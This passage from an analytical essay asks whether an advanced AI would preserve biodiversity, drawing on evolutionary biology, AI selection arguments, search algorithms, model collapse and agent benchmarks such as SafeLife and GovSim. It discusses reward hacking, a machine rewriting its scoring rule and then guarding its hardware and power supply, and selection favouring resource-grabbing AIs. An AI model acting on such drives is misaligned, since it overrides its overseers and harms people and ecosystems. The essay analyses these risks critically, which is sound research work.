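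Some ecological processes happen only on a large scale. The Amazon rainforest recycles much of its own rain, which a reserve of a few square kilometres couldn't do, and a small reserve can't hold a herd that migrates for hundreds of kilometres. An AI that wanted to understand such processes would need to keep large areas, but perhaps only one or two of each kind. The information argument likewise gives an AI only limited reason to preserve all of humanity, since a few thousand people could preserve most human genetic variety, though far less of human culture.

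### Could the same resources teach the AI more?

An AI deciding what to do with the Earth would compare the living world with everything it could put in its place, not only with lifeless planets and moons, the comparison Musk made for humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if an AI found people interesting, it could use their matter and energy in far more interesting ways, perhaps by building other minds to study. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a supplement to their *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that an AI that cared about truth above all would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free people are an inefficient way to produce truths. A forest full of beetles may also be an inefficient way to produce truths.

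A reader raised a similar objection to *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, arguing that it would be a great coincidence if a flourishing human society left alone were the best way to arrange molecules so that they keep producing surprises. An AI might prefer genetically engineered organisms or a machine designed to behave chaotically. The reply was that interference contaminates the data, much as a language model learns less from another model's output than from human writing.

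This reply relies on the claim that simulations are sterile, which is too strong. Every digit of pi follows from a short formula, but a machine still has to compute the digits to find out what they are. Schmidhuber mentions an IBM program from the 1990s that learned backgammon by playing against itself. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that a model trained carelessly on its own output can get worse, a problem called model collapse, but they cite methods that filter or change the output so that learning can continue. Keeping such learning going without human help is still an open problem.

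The essay is right that a simulation can't reveal a law of nature that nobody has put into it. But an AI could also get real-world data without forests, by building laboratories, breeding microbes in tanks or sending probes to other planets. Forest species have been evolving new chemistry for hundreds of millions of years, which gives them a large head start over any new laboratory. In a laboratory, though, the AI could work directly on the questions that matter for its goal.

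Suppose a forest yields ten useful discoveries in its first year of study, and the yearly number halves each decade. A laboratory on the same land would yield two a year indefinitely. The AI should study the forest first and replace it after about 23 years, when its yield drops below the laboratory's. If the laboratory were built in a desert or on an asteroid instead, the AI could have both, and the forest would only need to be worth more than the next best use of its land.

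Timing weakens the information argument. An AI that has just become independent of people would have the most to learn from living things, but it would also be least able to copy them and have the most use for their land. By the time it could spare the forests with little sacrifice, it might have already cleared them or learned most of what it wanted from them.

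## What can evolution tell us about how an agent treats diversity?

Evolution has no goals or plans, yet over nearly four billion years it has produced millions of species from simple cells. Some writers take this as evidence that lasting systems produce or need variety, and they expect the same of a lasting AI. This inference holds only if natural selection protects diversity and an agent that plans resembles natural selection in the relevant ways.

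### How diversity arises without a goal

Bacteria can diversify within days. In *Adaptive radiation in a heterogeneous environment*, Rainey and Travisano (1998) grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in small vessels of broth. They started each population from a single type of cell, so any inherited differences had to come from new mutations. They left some vessels still and shook the others, but otherwise treated them alike.

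Within three days, the still vessels contained several inherited types, which the researchers could tell apart by the colonies they formed on a plate. The variety lasted for the rest of the ten-day experiment. The shaken vessels contained only the original type.

Still broth has several niches, or ways to survive, because oxygen is plentiful at the surface and scarce below it. The original "smooth" cells live in the broth, but the cells of a mutant called the wrinkly spreader stick together in a floating mat, where they get both oxygen and food. Shaking the broth removes the differences between places, so the separate niches disappear.

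Niches preserve variety only if there are trade-offs, because a type that did best everywhere would replace all the others. Suppose the surface can feed 400 cells and the broth 600, and each type can feed in only one place. If there are ten surface cells and 990 broth cells, each surface cell has 40 times the food it needs, while the broth cells have about 60% of what they need. The surface type therefore multiplies until it reaches 400 cells, and the advantage it gets from being rare shrinks as it becomes more common.

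Rainey and Travisano tested for this advantage by adding one type to a population of another at a ratio of about one to 100. In five of the six pairings, the rare type gained on the common one. In the sixth, a third type called the fuzzy spreader could not invade a population of wrinkly spreaders. Wrinkly spreaders do worse when they are common partly because their mat sinks when it grows too heavy.

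The researchers also checked whether variety would last once it existed. They used a sample from each of ten diverse populations to start one still vessel and one shaken vessel. The still populations stayed diverse, but the shaken ones quickly lost most of their variety. When the researchers returned the shaken populations to still conditions, the variety came back. Soil experiments by van Houte et al. support these findings in more natural conditions. The same species has also split into specialists in well-mixed vessels that contained many kinds of food, so differences between places aren't the only possible cause of diversity.

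These experiments explain diversity without assuming that anything in the vessel benefits from diversity itself. The shaken populations survived with only one type, so a population doesn't always need variety to last. An agent that levelled a forest's varied ground and planted it evenly would have much the same effect as the shaking, even if it wasn't hostile to any of the species there. But a forest might take millions of years to replace lost species, whereas bacteria can replace lost types in a week.

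### Does selection protect the whole?

In the mid-twentieth century, some biologists believed that predators limit their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. Suppose foxes on an island eat rabbits, and some foxes carry a gene that makes them raise one fewer cub. The rabbits each of these foxes spares let its neighbours raise 1.5 extra cubs between them. Restraint increases the total number of cubs, but the gene becomes rarer because foxes that carry it leave fewer offspring than foxes that don't.

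A rule named after the biologist William Hamilton specifies when such a gene can spread. If restraint costs the fox C offspring and gives its neighbours B, the gene spreads when

rB > C,

where r measures how much more closely related the fox is to those neighbours than to the population at large. Here r would have to exceed two thirds, and even full siblings usually have an r of only a half. Restraint is more likely to evolve where animals can't travel far, because their neighbours are then mostly relatives. Moth larvae kept in such conditions evolved lower rates of cannibalism.

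Selection between groups might also favour restraint, if groups of restrained foxes died out less often and founded more new groups. But selection within groups usually acts faster, because individuals die and reproduce much more often than groups do. *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (Wade, 1976) describes an experiment on flour beetles under conditions favourable to group selection. Every 37 days, Wade started new populations from the largest existing ones in one treatment, and from the smallest in another. In the controls, he didn't choose between populations, so selection acted only within them.

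The control populations shrank from an average of more than 200 adults to about 50, so selection among individuals had greatly reduced group size. Despite this strong selection within groups, choosing between groups changed population size within three or four generations, so group selection can be powerful when an experimenter imposes it.

Wade reports that four traits changed in beetles selected for small populations: cannibalism, the number of eggs, the speed of development and body weight. Together they explained only part of the difference between treatments. Popular accounts simplify this result, reporting that the beetles ate one another's young instead of restraining their breeding. Wade had selected for the number of adults, so any inherited trait that affected that number could contribute. A breeder who wanted peaceful, restrained beetles would therefore have had little control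 over which traits changed.

Selection can even drive a population to extinction, which biologists call evolutionary suicide. Suppose a mutation lets an animal take 10% more food than its neighbours but destroys 5% of the food they all share. Carriers always do better than non-carriers, so the mutation spreads. Once every animal has it, none has an advantage and there is 5% less food. After fourteen such mutations have spread, less than half the food is left. If the population needs half to survive, it dies out, even though every mutation helped the animals that first carried it.

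Evolutionary suicide is much easier to find in models than in the wild, where it is hard to tell why a population vanished. Competition between species may also limit evolutionary suicide. If one species wastes a lot of energy fighting over nesting sites, a species that fights less may replace it, which reduces the waste but leaves one fewer species.

Species can harm one another on a planetary scale too. Cyanobacteria release oxygen as a waste product when they use sunlight to make food. In the Great Oxidation, which began about 2.4 billion years ago, this oxygen built up in the air. It was poisonous to many of the microbes alive at the time, and it may have helped cause a severe ice age by removing methane, a greenhouse gas. Microbes leave too few fossils for anyone to count the losses. Much later, oxygen made animals possible, so it probably increased diversity greatly in the long run.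 Neither effect influenced the selection of cyanobacteria, which spread because they could live on light, water and air.

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) observes that cyanobacteria have lasted about three billion years and horseshoe crabs more than 450 million, compared with 300,000 for our species. He argues that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates threats to its own species' survival. Evolutionary suicide, in which natural selection favors traits that drive a population extinct, is a counterexample, at least in theory. The comparison of lifespans is also lopsided, because it sets one young species against some of the oldest surviving lineages, and the lineage that led to humans is just as old as the horseshoe crab's. But Klotz is right that evolution offers little evidence that intelligence helps a species last, since only one species has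 the kind of general intelligence he describes, and it hasn't existed for long.

### Gaia and Daisyworld

The Gaia hypothesis is more hopeful. In the 1970s, Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis proposed that living things and their surroundings form a system that regulates the Earth's temperature and chemistry, keeping the planet fit for life. Lovelock later relied on this idea when he claimed that machines would need the living world to keep them cool.

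The molecular biologist Ford Doolittle argued in 1981 that organisms can't foresee what they will do to the planet, and that he knew of no way for natural selection to favor a species for keeping it habitable. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Richard Dawkins added that the Earth can't have evolved the ability to regulate itself as animals evolved eyes, because there is no population of competing planets that reproduce. He also imagined plants that used energy to make oxygen for the good of all. A mutant that made none would save that energy and leave more offspring, so the oxygen-making plants would disappear. Real plants avoid this problem because they release oxygen as a by-product of feeding themselves, but nothing ensures that the by-product is good for other organisms.

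Lovelock and Andrew Watson answered in 1983 with a simple model called Daisyworld, an imaginary planet orbiting a star that slowly brightens. The planet has black daisies, which absorb sunlight and warm their surroundings, and white daisies, which reflect sunlight and cool them. Both grow best at 22.5 °C. When the star is dim, black daisies are warmer and grow faster, and as they spread they warm the whole planet. As the star brightens, white daisies take over and cool the planet.

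For the populations of black and white daisies to both stay constant, each kind must grow exactly as fast as it dies. They have the same death rate, so they must also have the same growth rate. In a simple version of the model, patches of black daisies are always 10 degrees warmer than patches of white ones, and growth falls off equally on either side of 22.5 °C. The growth rates therefore match only when the white patches are at 17.5 °C and the black ones at 27.5 °C. A brighter star changes the proportions of the two kinds but not these temperatures. With Watson and Lovelock's settings, the planet's average temperature is as follows.

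| Brightness of the star | Without daisies | With daisies |
|---|---|---|
| 74% of standard | 5 °C | 26 °C |
| 100% | 27 °C | 22 °C |
| 136% | 51 °C | 19 °C |

Daisyworld answers the objection about foresight, because it regulates its temperature without planning and without competing planets. But it works because Watson and Lovelock assumed that whatever helps a daisy also helps the planet. Black daisies spread in the cold, and their spread warms the whole planet. Cyanobacteria, by contrast, spread by a process that poisoned many of their neighbours. If each kind of daisy warmed its own patch but cooled the planet, or the reverse, the same competition would push the temperature away from the optimum.

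The model also gives little support to the idea that a stable planet protects variety. Suppose a grey daisy appears that is exactly as reflective as bare ground. In the same equations, its patches are at 22.5 °C whenever black and white daisies are in balance, so it grows about 9% faster than either and spreads. Under a bright star, the planet then warms a little until white daisies grow as fast as grey ones, and the black daisies die out, although the planet remains habitable. If the grey daisies also saved energy by not making pigment, as Dawkins's mutant plants did by not making oxygen, the planet would warm further before white daisies could compete.

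Starting in 2014, Doolittle defended a limited version of Gaia, arguing that natural selection can work through survival alone, without reproduction. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 living planets, life happens to stabilize the climate on 100, and each of those has a 10% chance of losing all its life in any billion years. For each of the other 900, the chance is 60%. After four billion years, about 66 of the stable planets and 23 of the others would still have life, so roughly three quarters of the survivors would have a stabilizing biosphere. A very old biosphere is therefore more likely than a young one to have features that helped it last.

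This process removes failures, but it can't accumulate improvements over many generations, as ordinary selection can. Life's long survival on Earth is also weak evidence that the process happened here, because people could only have evolved on a planet where life had survived, whether by regulation or by luck.

Doolittle's defence doesn't require particular species to survive, either. He compares processes such as the nitrogen cycle to songs, and the organisms that carry them out to singers. A song can last billions of years while the singers change. If a stable planet needs the nitrogen cycle, it needs some organisms to carry it out, but an agent that wanted to preserve the cycle could still replace thousands of species of soil microbes with a few hardy ones.

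### What doesn't carry over to a planner

Unlike natural selection, an agent that plans can foresee harm. The animals in the example of evolutionary suicide couldn't anticipate the mutations still to come, but a planner could work out after the second or third step where the series was heading, and stop. Cyanobacteria might have limited the oxygen they released if they had been able to plan and had needed the other microbes.

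Foresight also makes new kinds of destruction possible. Evolution doesn't favor a trait whose only benefit lies in the distant future, so no other species has cleared a forest to make room for something it would build ten years later, as people regularly do. Selection also rarely eliminates a rare type that has its own niche, but a planner that finds the type inconvenient can hunt down every last member.

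Selection works on populations, but the agent might be a single machine. The bacteria stayed diverse because no type could control the whole vessel and each did better when it was rare. A machine in charge of the planet would be in the position of the researchers, who could change the environment by shaking the vessel. Being rare would protect a species only if the machine chose to leave its niche alone.

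Evolution changes existing bodies in small steps, and each intermediate form has to survive, so it can't redesign an organism from scratch. The giraffe has a nerve that runs from its brain down into its chest and back up to its throat, a detour of several metres, because it inherited a route that was short in its fishlike ancestors. Every known intelligent animal eats other living things and carries microbes that help digest them. This dependence on other species may likewise be partly a result of how evolution builds animals rather than a requirement of intelligence.

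A machine's designers could start from scratch, and so could the machine, once it could manage without people. The machine could build a complete alternative to its existing power stations and chip factories before giving them up, whereas an animal can't grow a second digestive system and test it before discarding the first.

Symbiosis, in which two species live closely together, often to the benefit of both, is a possible model for machines and the living world, but some partnerships weaken when one partner can get what it needs more easily elsewhere. The mitochondria in our cells descend from free-living bacteria that moved into another cell well over a billion years ago. They have since lost most of their genes, and neither partner can now live without the other. Clover depends less on the bacteria in its roots, which supply it with nitrogen in return for sugar. When a farmer adds nitrogen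 fertilizer, the plant can get nitrogen with less energy, and it forms fewer of the root lumps that house the bacteria.

A machine that could find substitutes for the services of living things would be more like clover than like mitochondria. Unlike the ancestors of mitochondria, it could also foresee becoming permanently dependent and keep alternatives available. Even a permanent partnership might not protect much variety. Leafcutter ants can't live without the fungus they farm, but a colony usually grows a single strain and feeds it leaves cut from many kinds of plant.

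### Does intelligence need many values?

Even if a machine wouldn't treat species as evolution does, evolution might show what a mind needs in order to work. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen points out that an animal can't learn to avoid poisonous berries if the first one kills it. Evolution gave it a dislike of bitter tastes, so it spits the berry out. Following the psychologist Donald Campbell, he calls such mechanisms vicarious selectors, because they reject a bad action before natural selection rejects the animal. Animals have many of them, including thirst, pain and fear. They often conflict, which helps to stop any one from pushing the animal to extremes.

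Heylighen then argues that a machine with a single goal would be overwhelmed by the number of possible actions. A chess player with 30 possible moves in each of 60 turns faces about 4 × 10^88 sequences of moves, more than anyone could check, and the real world offers far more possibilities than a chessboard. A mind therefore needs a way to decide what is relevant before it starts to calculate. He thinks animals use their values to do this, and language models use the human values they absorb along with human knowledge. On this view, a superintelligent paperclip maker is close to impossible.

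Chess programs suggest a problem with this argument, because they have only one goal but play far better than people while checking only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves. They use learned estimates of which positions are promising, and all of them serve the goal of winning. Heylighen would reply that such shortcuts work only for a particular type of problem. That is a good reason to expect a general agent to need many rules of thumb, but not to expect it to have many final goals. The pi machine could use a thousand rules of thumb about power stations, weather and people to compute more digits.

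He could also reply that means often turn into ends. People enjoy sweet food for its own sake, although the taste evolved because it led their ancestors to calories. Training might similarly leave a machine with a mixture of final values that no designer chose. But those values needn't include concern for other species, however many there are. A machine might value accuracy, speed, novelty and its users' approval, balance them sensibly, and still clear the forest, just as people have cleared a great deal of forest while balancing many values.

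The claim that language models absorb human values is more promising, because many people value nature. Heylighen imagines asking a model to design the most efficient paperclip factory. He argues that it would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in human writing makes that a plausible next step. But a plan to fell part of a forest and open an iron mine is plausible, because people have written many plans like it. Values learned this way would protect better against acts that horrify people than against ordinary farming, mining and building, which have destroyed far more habitat.

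Learned values may also weaken when developers train a model to get results. Heylighen himself describes reward hacking, in which an AI finds a shortcut that raises its score without doing what its designers intended. If developers reward a model for making paperclips cheaply and don't penalize it for destroying habitat, training could lead it to drop whatever regard for forests it had learned from text.

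Heylighen's claim that AI lacks the drive of living things to maintain themselves counts against the dependence argument. If its electricity failed, a language model would stop and wouldn't try to restore the power. He concludes that AI has no motive of its own to dominate people. But a machine without this drive also has no selfish reason to protect the river that cools it. If it needs to keep running to finish a task, it has a reason to protect the river, but only until the task ends.

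He expects AI to remain helpful because people select it for usefulness, much as farmers select crops. Wheat has no drive to dominate, yet farmers grow it on more than 200 million hectares, and many of those fields were once grassland full of other species. A perfectly obedient AI could also displace other species if enough of its users wanted farmland, metal or electricity, so its treatment of diversity would depend on what they asked for.

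### What would competition among AIs favour?

Selection for usefulness might also give way to selection for gaining resources and influence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition would favour selfish AIs. By "selfish" he means that an AI's behaviour spreads its own kind at the expense of others, whether or not it has selfish feelings. Natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals differ, they pass on their traits, and some traits lead to more copies than others. AI systems already differ, and developers build new ones by copying and adjusting those that did well. Hendrycks expects companies and armed forces to hand more and more decisions to AI, because those that hold back will lose to rivals. The AIs that spread most would then be those best at gaining resources and influence, whatever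 their designers intended.

Selection for growth would be bad for a machine that valued nature. Suppose two AI-run companies start out the same size. One refuses to clear forests and grows by 20% a year, while the other clears them and grows by 25%. After 30 years, the second is 3.4 times as large and owns 77% of their combined assets. The first company's AI may still care about forests as much as before, but it controls much less of the land. Its owners may also have replaced it with a copy of the second company's AI.

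Competition on these terms is avoidable. If a law stopped both companies from clearing forests, the one that wanted to spare them would lose nothing by doing so. Hendrycks himself recommends institutions that limit competition, along with careful design of AI systems' goals. People have also bred dogs for thousands of years without making them more selfish towards their owners, because breeders could see what the dogs did and chose which ones had puppies. The important difference between Heylighen's prediction and Hendrycks's is who does the selecting and what they can observe. Investors who look only at profit are a little like Wade counting his beetles, because they may get the number they select for through traits they never looked at.

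Competing AIs might become diverse themselves. If some jobs require speed and others require care, and no system is best at both, different types could coexist, as the bacteria did in still broth. But diversity among AIs would not necessarily preserve diversity among living species.

A more ambitious argument, which draws on the philosopher Nick Land, is that selection limits which goals can survive. Its defenders accept that a superintelligent paperclip maker is possible, but they expect it to lose to rivals. A mind whose understanding of the world changes has to keep working out what its old goal means in new terms, which takes effort. A rival that simply wanted to become more intelligent would have less of this work to do. Over time, the surviving minds would be those that had come to treat intelligence as an end rather than a means.

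However, the effort might be very small. A patient pi machine could put everything into growth now and compute its digits later, so it would behave just like its rival for a long time. Its goal is also easy to keep track of, because mathematics defines the digits of pi exactly. "A healthy forest" is much harder to define, because an agent that wanted one would have to decide whether engineered trees count and how many species the forest may lose. If selection works against goals that are hard to translate, concern for nature would be among the first goals to disappear.

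Selection of this kind also requires rivals. If one machine gained control of the planet early on, it could keep whatever goal it already had. Defenders of the argument reply that it would still have to watch for threats, repair itself and control its own copies, so it could never stop getting smarter. Those tasks explain why it would keep using its intelligence, but it could do so indefinitely without wanting intelligence for its own sake. A mind that did want intelligence above all would value forests themselves no more than the pi machine would, so its only reason to preserve them would be the limited one given by the information argument.

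Menezes (2016), by contrast, concluded in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* that any designed superintelligence would eventually rewrite its own scoring rule and become inert, while an evolved one would aim to persist and would be dangerous to people. His example is a program that solves a sliding-block puzzle and scores 100 points minus one for each move. The best solution under this rule takes two moves and scores 98. But if the program could change the rule to give an infinite score for any arrangement, it would have no reason to move a block.

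An inert machine would leave the forest alone, but the argument applies only to a machine whose goal is a high score for its own sake. The pi machine would refuse the rewrite because it would lead to fewer digits of pi. Even a machine whose goal was the score might not stay idle. A real computer can store only finite numbers, so after setting its score to the highest possible number, the machine could still try to keep it there for as long as possible. It would then have reason to guard its hardware and secure its power supply, and it might clear the forest to make room for more solar panels.

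## What have experiments shown about diversity and artificial optimizers?

Menezes reasoned about what an optimizer would do, but researchers can also build optimizers and observe them. Their experiments bear on two questions that are easy to confuse: whether an optimizer works better when it keeps varied designs or data inside its own search, and whether it protects varied things in the world around it. An optimizer could use variety in its search without protecting variety in the world.

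### Rewarding what is new

Many search programs imitate evolution by generating candidate designs, scoring each one by how close it comes to a goal, and making altered copies of the best. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argued that this can fail because the designs that lead to the goal often score worse at first. For example, a person escaping a woven finger trap has to push both fingers further in, which a score for pulling them apart would never reward.

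Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. The program keeps an archive of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. It scores a new candidate by its average distance from the k most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population:

(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k.

If k is 3 and the nearest behaviours are at distances of 2, 4 and 6, the candidate scores 4. A walking robot that falls over in a new way scores well at first. Once the program has found many ways to fall, a robot has to stay up to score well.

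Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on simulated robots in mazes with dead ends close to the goal. Scoring robots by how near the goal they finish tends to produce robots that end up in the dead ends, because leaving a dead end means moving further from the goal. Novelty search instead rewarded robots for finishing where no earlier robot had. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that solved the maze.

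| Maze | Novelty search | Scoring by closeness to the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |

In the hard maze, selecting robots by how close they got to the goal worked no better than selecting them at random. But novelty search also failed nearly every time once robots could leave the maze, because a robot could always do something new by heading off in a slightly different direction.

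The kind of variety mattered more than how finely the program measured it. When the program distinguished only 16 regions of the hard maze, it still found solutions, though it needed about three times as many trials. When it counted robots as different only if they finished at different distances from the goal, it succeeded in 11 of 40 runs, because robots in opposite corners could count as the same. This resembles Santana's complaint about biodiversity, since variety helped the search only if it was of a relevant kind.

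*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) presents MAP-Elites, an algorithm that searches for variety while also pursuing a goal. Suppose an engineer wants fast robots. The algorithm works as follows.

1. The engineer chooses the features in which designs should vary, such as height and weight, and divides each into ranges. Ten ranges of each make a grid of 100 cells.
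2. The program generates some random robots, measures them, and puts each in the cell that matches its height and weight. If several belong in the same cell, it keeps only the fastest.
3. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes an altered copy of the robot there.
4. It puts the copy in the matching cell if that cell is empty or the copy is faster than the occupant, which it then discards.
5. It repeats the last two steps until time runs out.

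Each cell works like a niche in Rainey and Travisano's still broth, because robots compete only with others of similar height and weight. A slow design can survive if nothing faster shares its cell, and an altered copy of it may be the best robot of a quite different shape. Mouret and Clune reported that the algorithm often found a better single design than programs that searched only for the best one, though they called their experiments preliminary.

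### AlphaEvolve and its successors

The same idea now helps to improve software and mathematics. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score it. The system shows a language model several earlier programs, asks for a change, runs the result, and stores it with its score. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that had been the best known for 56 years. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it also improved on the best known answer for about a fifth.

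The system's store of programs draws on MAP-Elites and on "islands", separate populations that develop independently. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that the original paper gives few further details, so later systems are a better guide to how this works. The system in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) keeps up to 25 programs on five islands by default. To choose a program to change, it takes the best one on the current island 70% of the time and explores the others 30% of the time. It also copies each island's best program to neighbouring islands. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves methods for finding documents, gives each island its own grid, which sorts programs by length and by how much they differ from the rest. The paper's reason is that always changing the best program would quickly stall the search.

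*AlphaEvolve* doesn't test that reason directly. It reports that results got much worse when the system started from the same initial program every time. Building on earlier programs therefore helps, but a system could do that while keeping only the few best. *CodeEvolve* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of variety. It compared two versions of MAP-Elites against a simple rule that admits a new program only if it beats the worst one in a population of limited size. It reports that MAP-Elites was "clearly necessary" to beat AlphaEvolve's results, and that the version with unevenly shaped cells did best.

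The experiments provide decent evidence that an optimizer facing a hard problem should keep varied candidates. This gives the pi machine a reason to store many designs for coolers and solar panels, but not to keep many kinds of tree. A million 10-kilobyte programs fit into 10 gigabytes, whereas a forest occupies land that could hold panels. The programs are also variations on something the machine is trying to improve, and most species are not.

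MAP-Elites is a worrying model for conservation, even if, as a defender of diversity could argue, a machine that had learned the value of variety in its own searches would apply the lesson more widely. The algorithm keeps one solution per cell and discards the runner-up, however good. An agent that managed a forest this way would keep one species for each role and lose the apparently redundant ones that provide insurance in a drought. It would also need someone to decide which features get a cell.

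### Learning from one's own output

Variety can also matter in the data a machine learns from. Language models now write much of the new text on the internet. Later models that learn from it risk model collapse, the decline that can follow when models train on their own output. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts the best-known demonstration, by Shumailov and colleagues in 2024, in which rare events in the original data disappeared and the models' behaviour narrowed.

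Even a model that copies frequencies perfectly can lose rare things by chance. Suppose one sentence in a collection of 1,000 mentions kingfishers. A model learns this frequency and writes 1,000 new sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions a kingfisher. If each new model learns only from the previous model's sentences, kingfishers can't reappear once they are lost. The chance that they have disappeared is about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. Rare gene variants disappear from small populations in the same way.

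Larger samples slow the loss but don't prevent it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) considers data that follow a bell curve and models that learn only from the previous model's output. It proves that the expected error is at least

1 − exp(−T²d / (128πn)),

where T is the number of rounds, n is the size of the smallest sample, and d measures the complexity of the data. Because the formula depends on T²/n, four times as much data per round only doubles the number of rounds before the guaranteed error reaches a given level.

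In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied to the early warnings. They found that collapse did not occur if each model learned from the original data plus everything earlier models had produced. In the kingfisher example, the original sentences would make up only an eleventh of the collection after ten rounds, but they would still include the one about the kingfisher.

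As of 2026, researchers still disagree about how much this settles. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models learn only from synthetic data, meaning data that other models produced, and warns that even a small proportion of it can cause collapse. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. But *The Deterministic Horizon* finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome, and *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites a new paper on a simple statistical case, *Model collapse is avoidable even as real data vanishes*. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) takes a middle position, that the outcome depends on how good the first model was, how much real data remains, and how the sample size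 changes.

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues meant error that grows without limit, while the proof about 0.1% concerns a model that stops improving as it receives more data. A model could avoid the first problem and still have the second. Consistent with this, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data ends up worse than one trained purely on real data. The essay *Dream machine* (2026) describes the published evidence on systems people use as mixed, and companies mostly don't disclose how much synthetic text they filter out.

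Model collapse gives an AI a good reason to keep its original data, as Schmidhuber advised. An AI that studied forests through its own simulations would probably lose track of the rare species first, so it should keep the recordings and genomes it started with. But it could store those on hard drives without keeping the forest. It would have a stronger reason to keep the forest itself if it needed fresh data, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists regular additions of new real data among the remedies. However, the fresh data would have to come from whatever the AI was trying to model. A language model would need new writing from people, few of whom write about species such as beetles.

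### Disturbing what the task doesn't mention

To test whether optimizers protect things outside themselves, researchers have to include something in the environment that an optimizer could damage. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) did this with a version of the Game of Life, a grid in which each square is alive or dead. Under the standard rules, a live square survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead one comes to life if exactly three are. Simple arrangements can grow into elaborate moving patterns, and disturbing one square can change a large area many steps later.

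In SafeLife, an agent moves around such a grid and earns points for a task, such as building patterns on marked squares. The grid also contains patterns unrelated to the task. The researchers trained agents by trial and error and then measured what happened to those patterns. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains that the measurement averages the state of the grid over a series of steps after the agent has finished, to capture delayed effects. The agents did their tasks well but tended to cause large side effects.

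Wainwright and Eckersley's SafeLife paper also tested subtracting points for an agent's impact on the grid. The size of the penalty matters. Suppose a shortcut through a pattern gains the agent 3 points and disturbs 12 squares. With a penalty of 0.1 points per square, the agent still gains 1.8 points overall. With a penalty of 0.5, it loses 3. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) describes a subtler method, in which the agent has to preserve its ability to pursue an auxiliary goal. This resembles the argument that agents should keep their options open, except that the programmers had to add the motive.

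SafeLife supports the modest claim that an agent doesn't avoid damage merely because it is good at its task. It provides very little evidence for or against the dependence argument, because the agents didn't need the patterns they disturbed. They were also small learning programs with no information about anything beyond the grid. A language model trained on a great deal of text about side effects might behave differently.

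### Five language models and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gave language models a resource they did need. In its simulation, GovSim, five copies of a model share a lake that can hold 100 tonnes of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, and then they all see the results and talk. The remaining fish double in number, up to the 100-tonne limit, but if fewer than 5 tonnes are left, the stock collapses. The agents can therefore catch 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic for sheep on a shared pasture and factories on a shared river.

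As with the boats on the island's lake, restraint makes sense for an agent only if the others hold back too. Below the limit, a tonne left in the water doubles in a month, but if all five agents share the result equally, the one that left it gets back only 0.4 tonnes.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five times in each scenario. They counted a run as a survival if the resource lasted 12 months.

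| Model | Survival rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% |
| Eight other models | 0% |

Four of the models that scored zero used up the whole resource in the first month of every run. Distrust wasn't the only reason, since models asked to choose a harvest with no group involved picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. The models that did better on that test sustained the lake for longer.

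Agents overused the resource by 22% more without the monthly conversation. When the researchers added a greedy newcomer to an established group of four GPT-4o agents, survival fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. The researchers also told each agent, in a sentence added to its memory, that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. The resource then lasted four months longer on average. Piatti and colleagues call this intervention universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable amount, so it may have helped by sparing them the arithmetic rather than by making them more considerate.

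### Newer models in the same game

These models are now old. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5 122B. Five agents again share a lake, but each needs 7 units of fish per round and leaves the game permanently if it can't get them from its catch or savings. In half of the runs, agents could also write laws, such as catch limits, as short computer programs and vote on them. The table shows how often all five agents survived all 12 rounds, out of 40 runs for each figure.

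| Fish the lake can sustainably supply (the five agents need 35) | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per round | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seem to have helped when fish were plentiful, but the evidence is weak. If laws made no difference, a gap as large as the one in the top row would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time, or 21% after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made.

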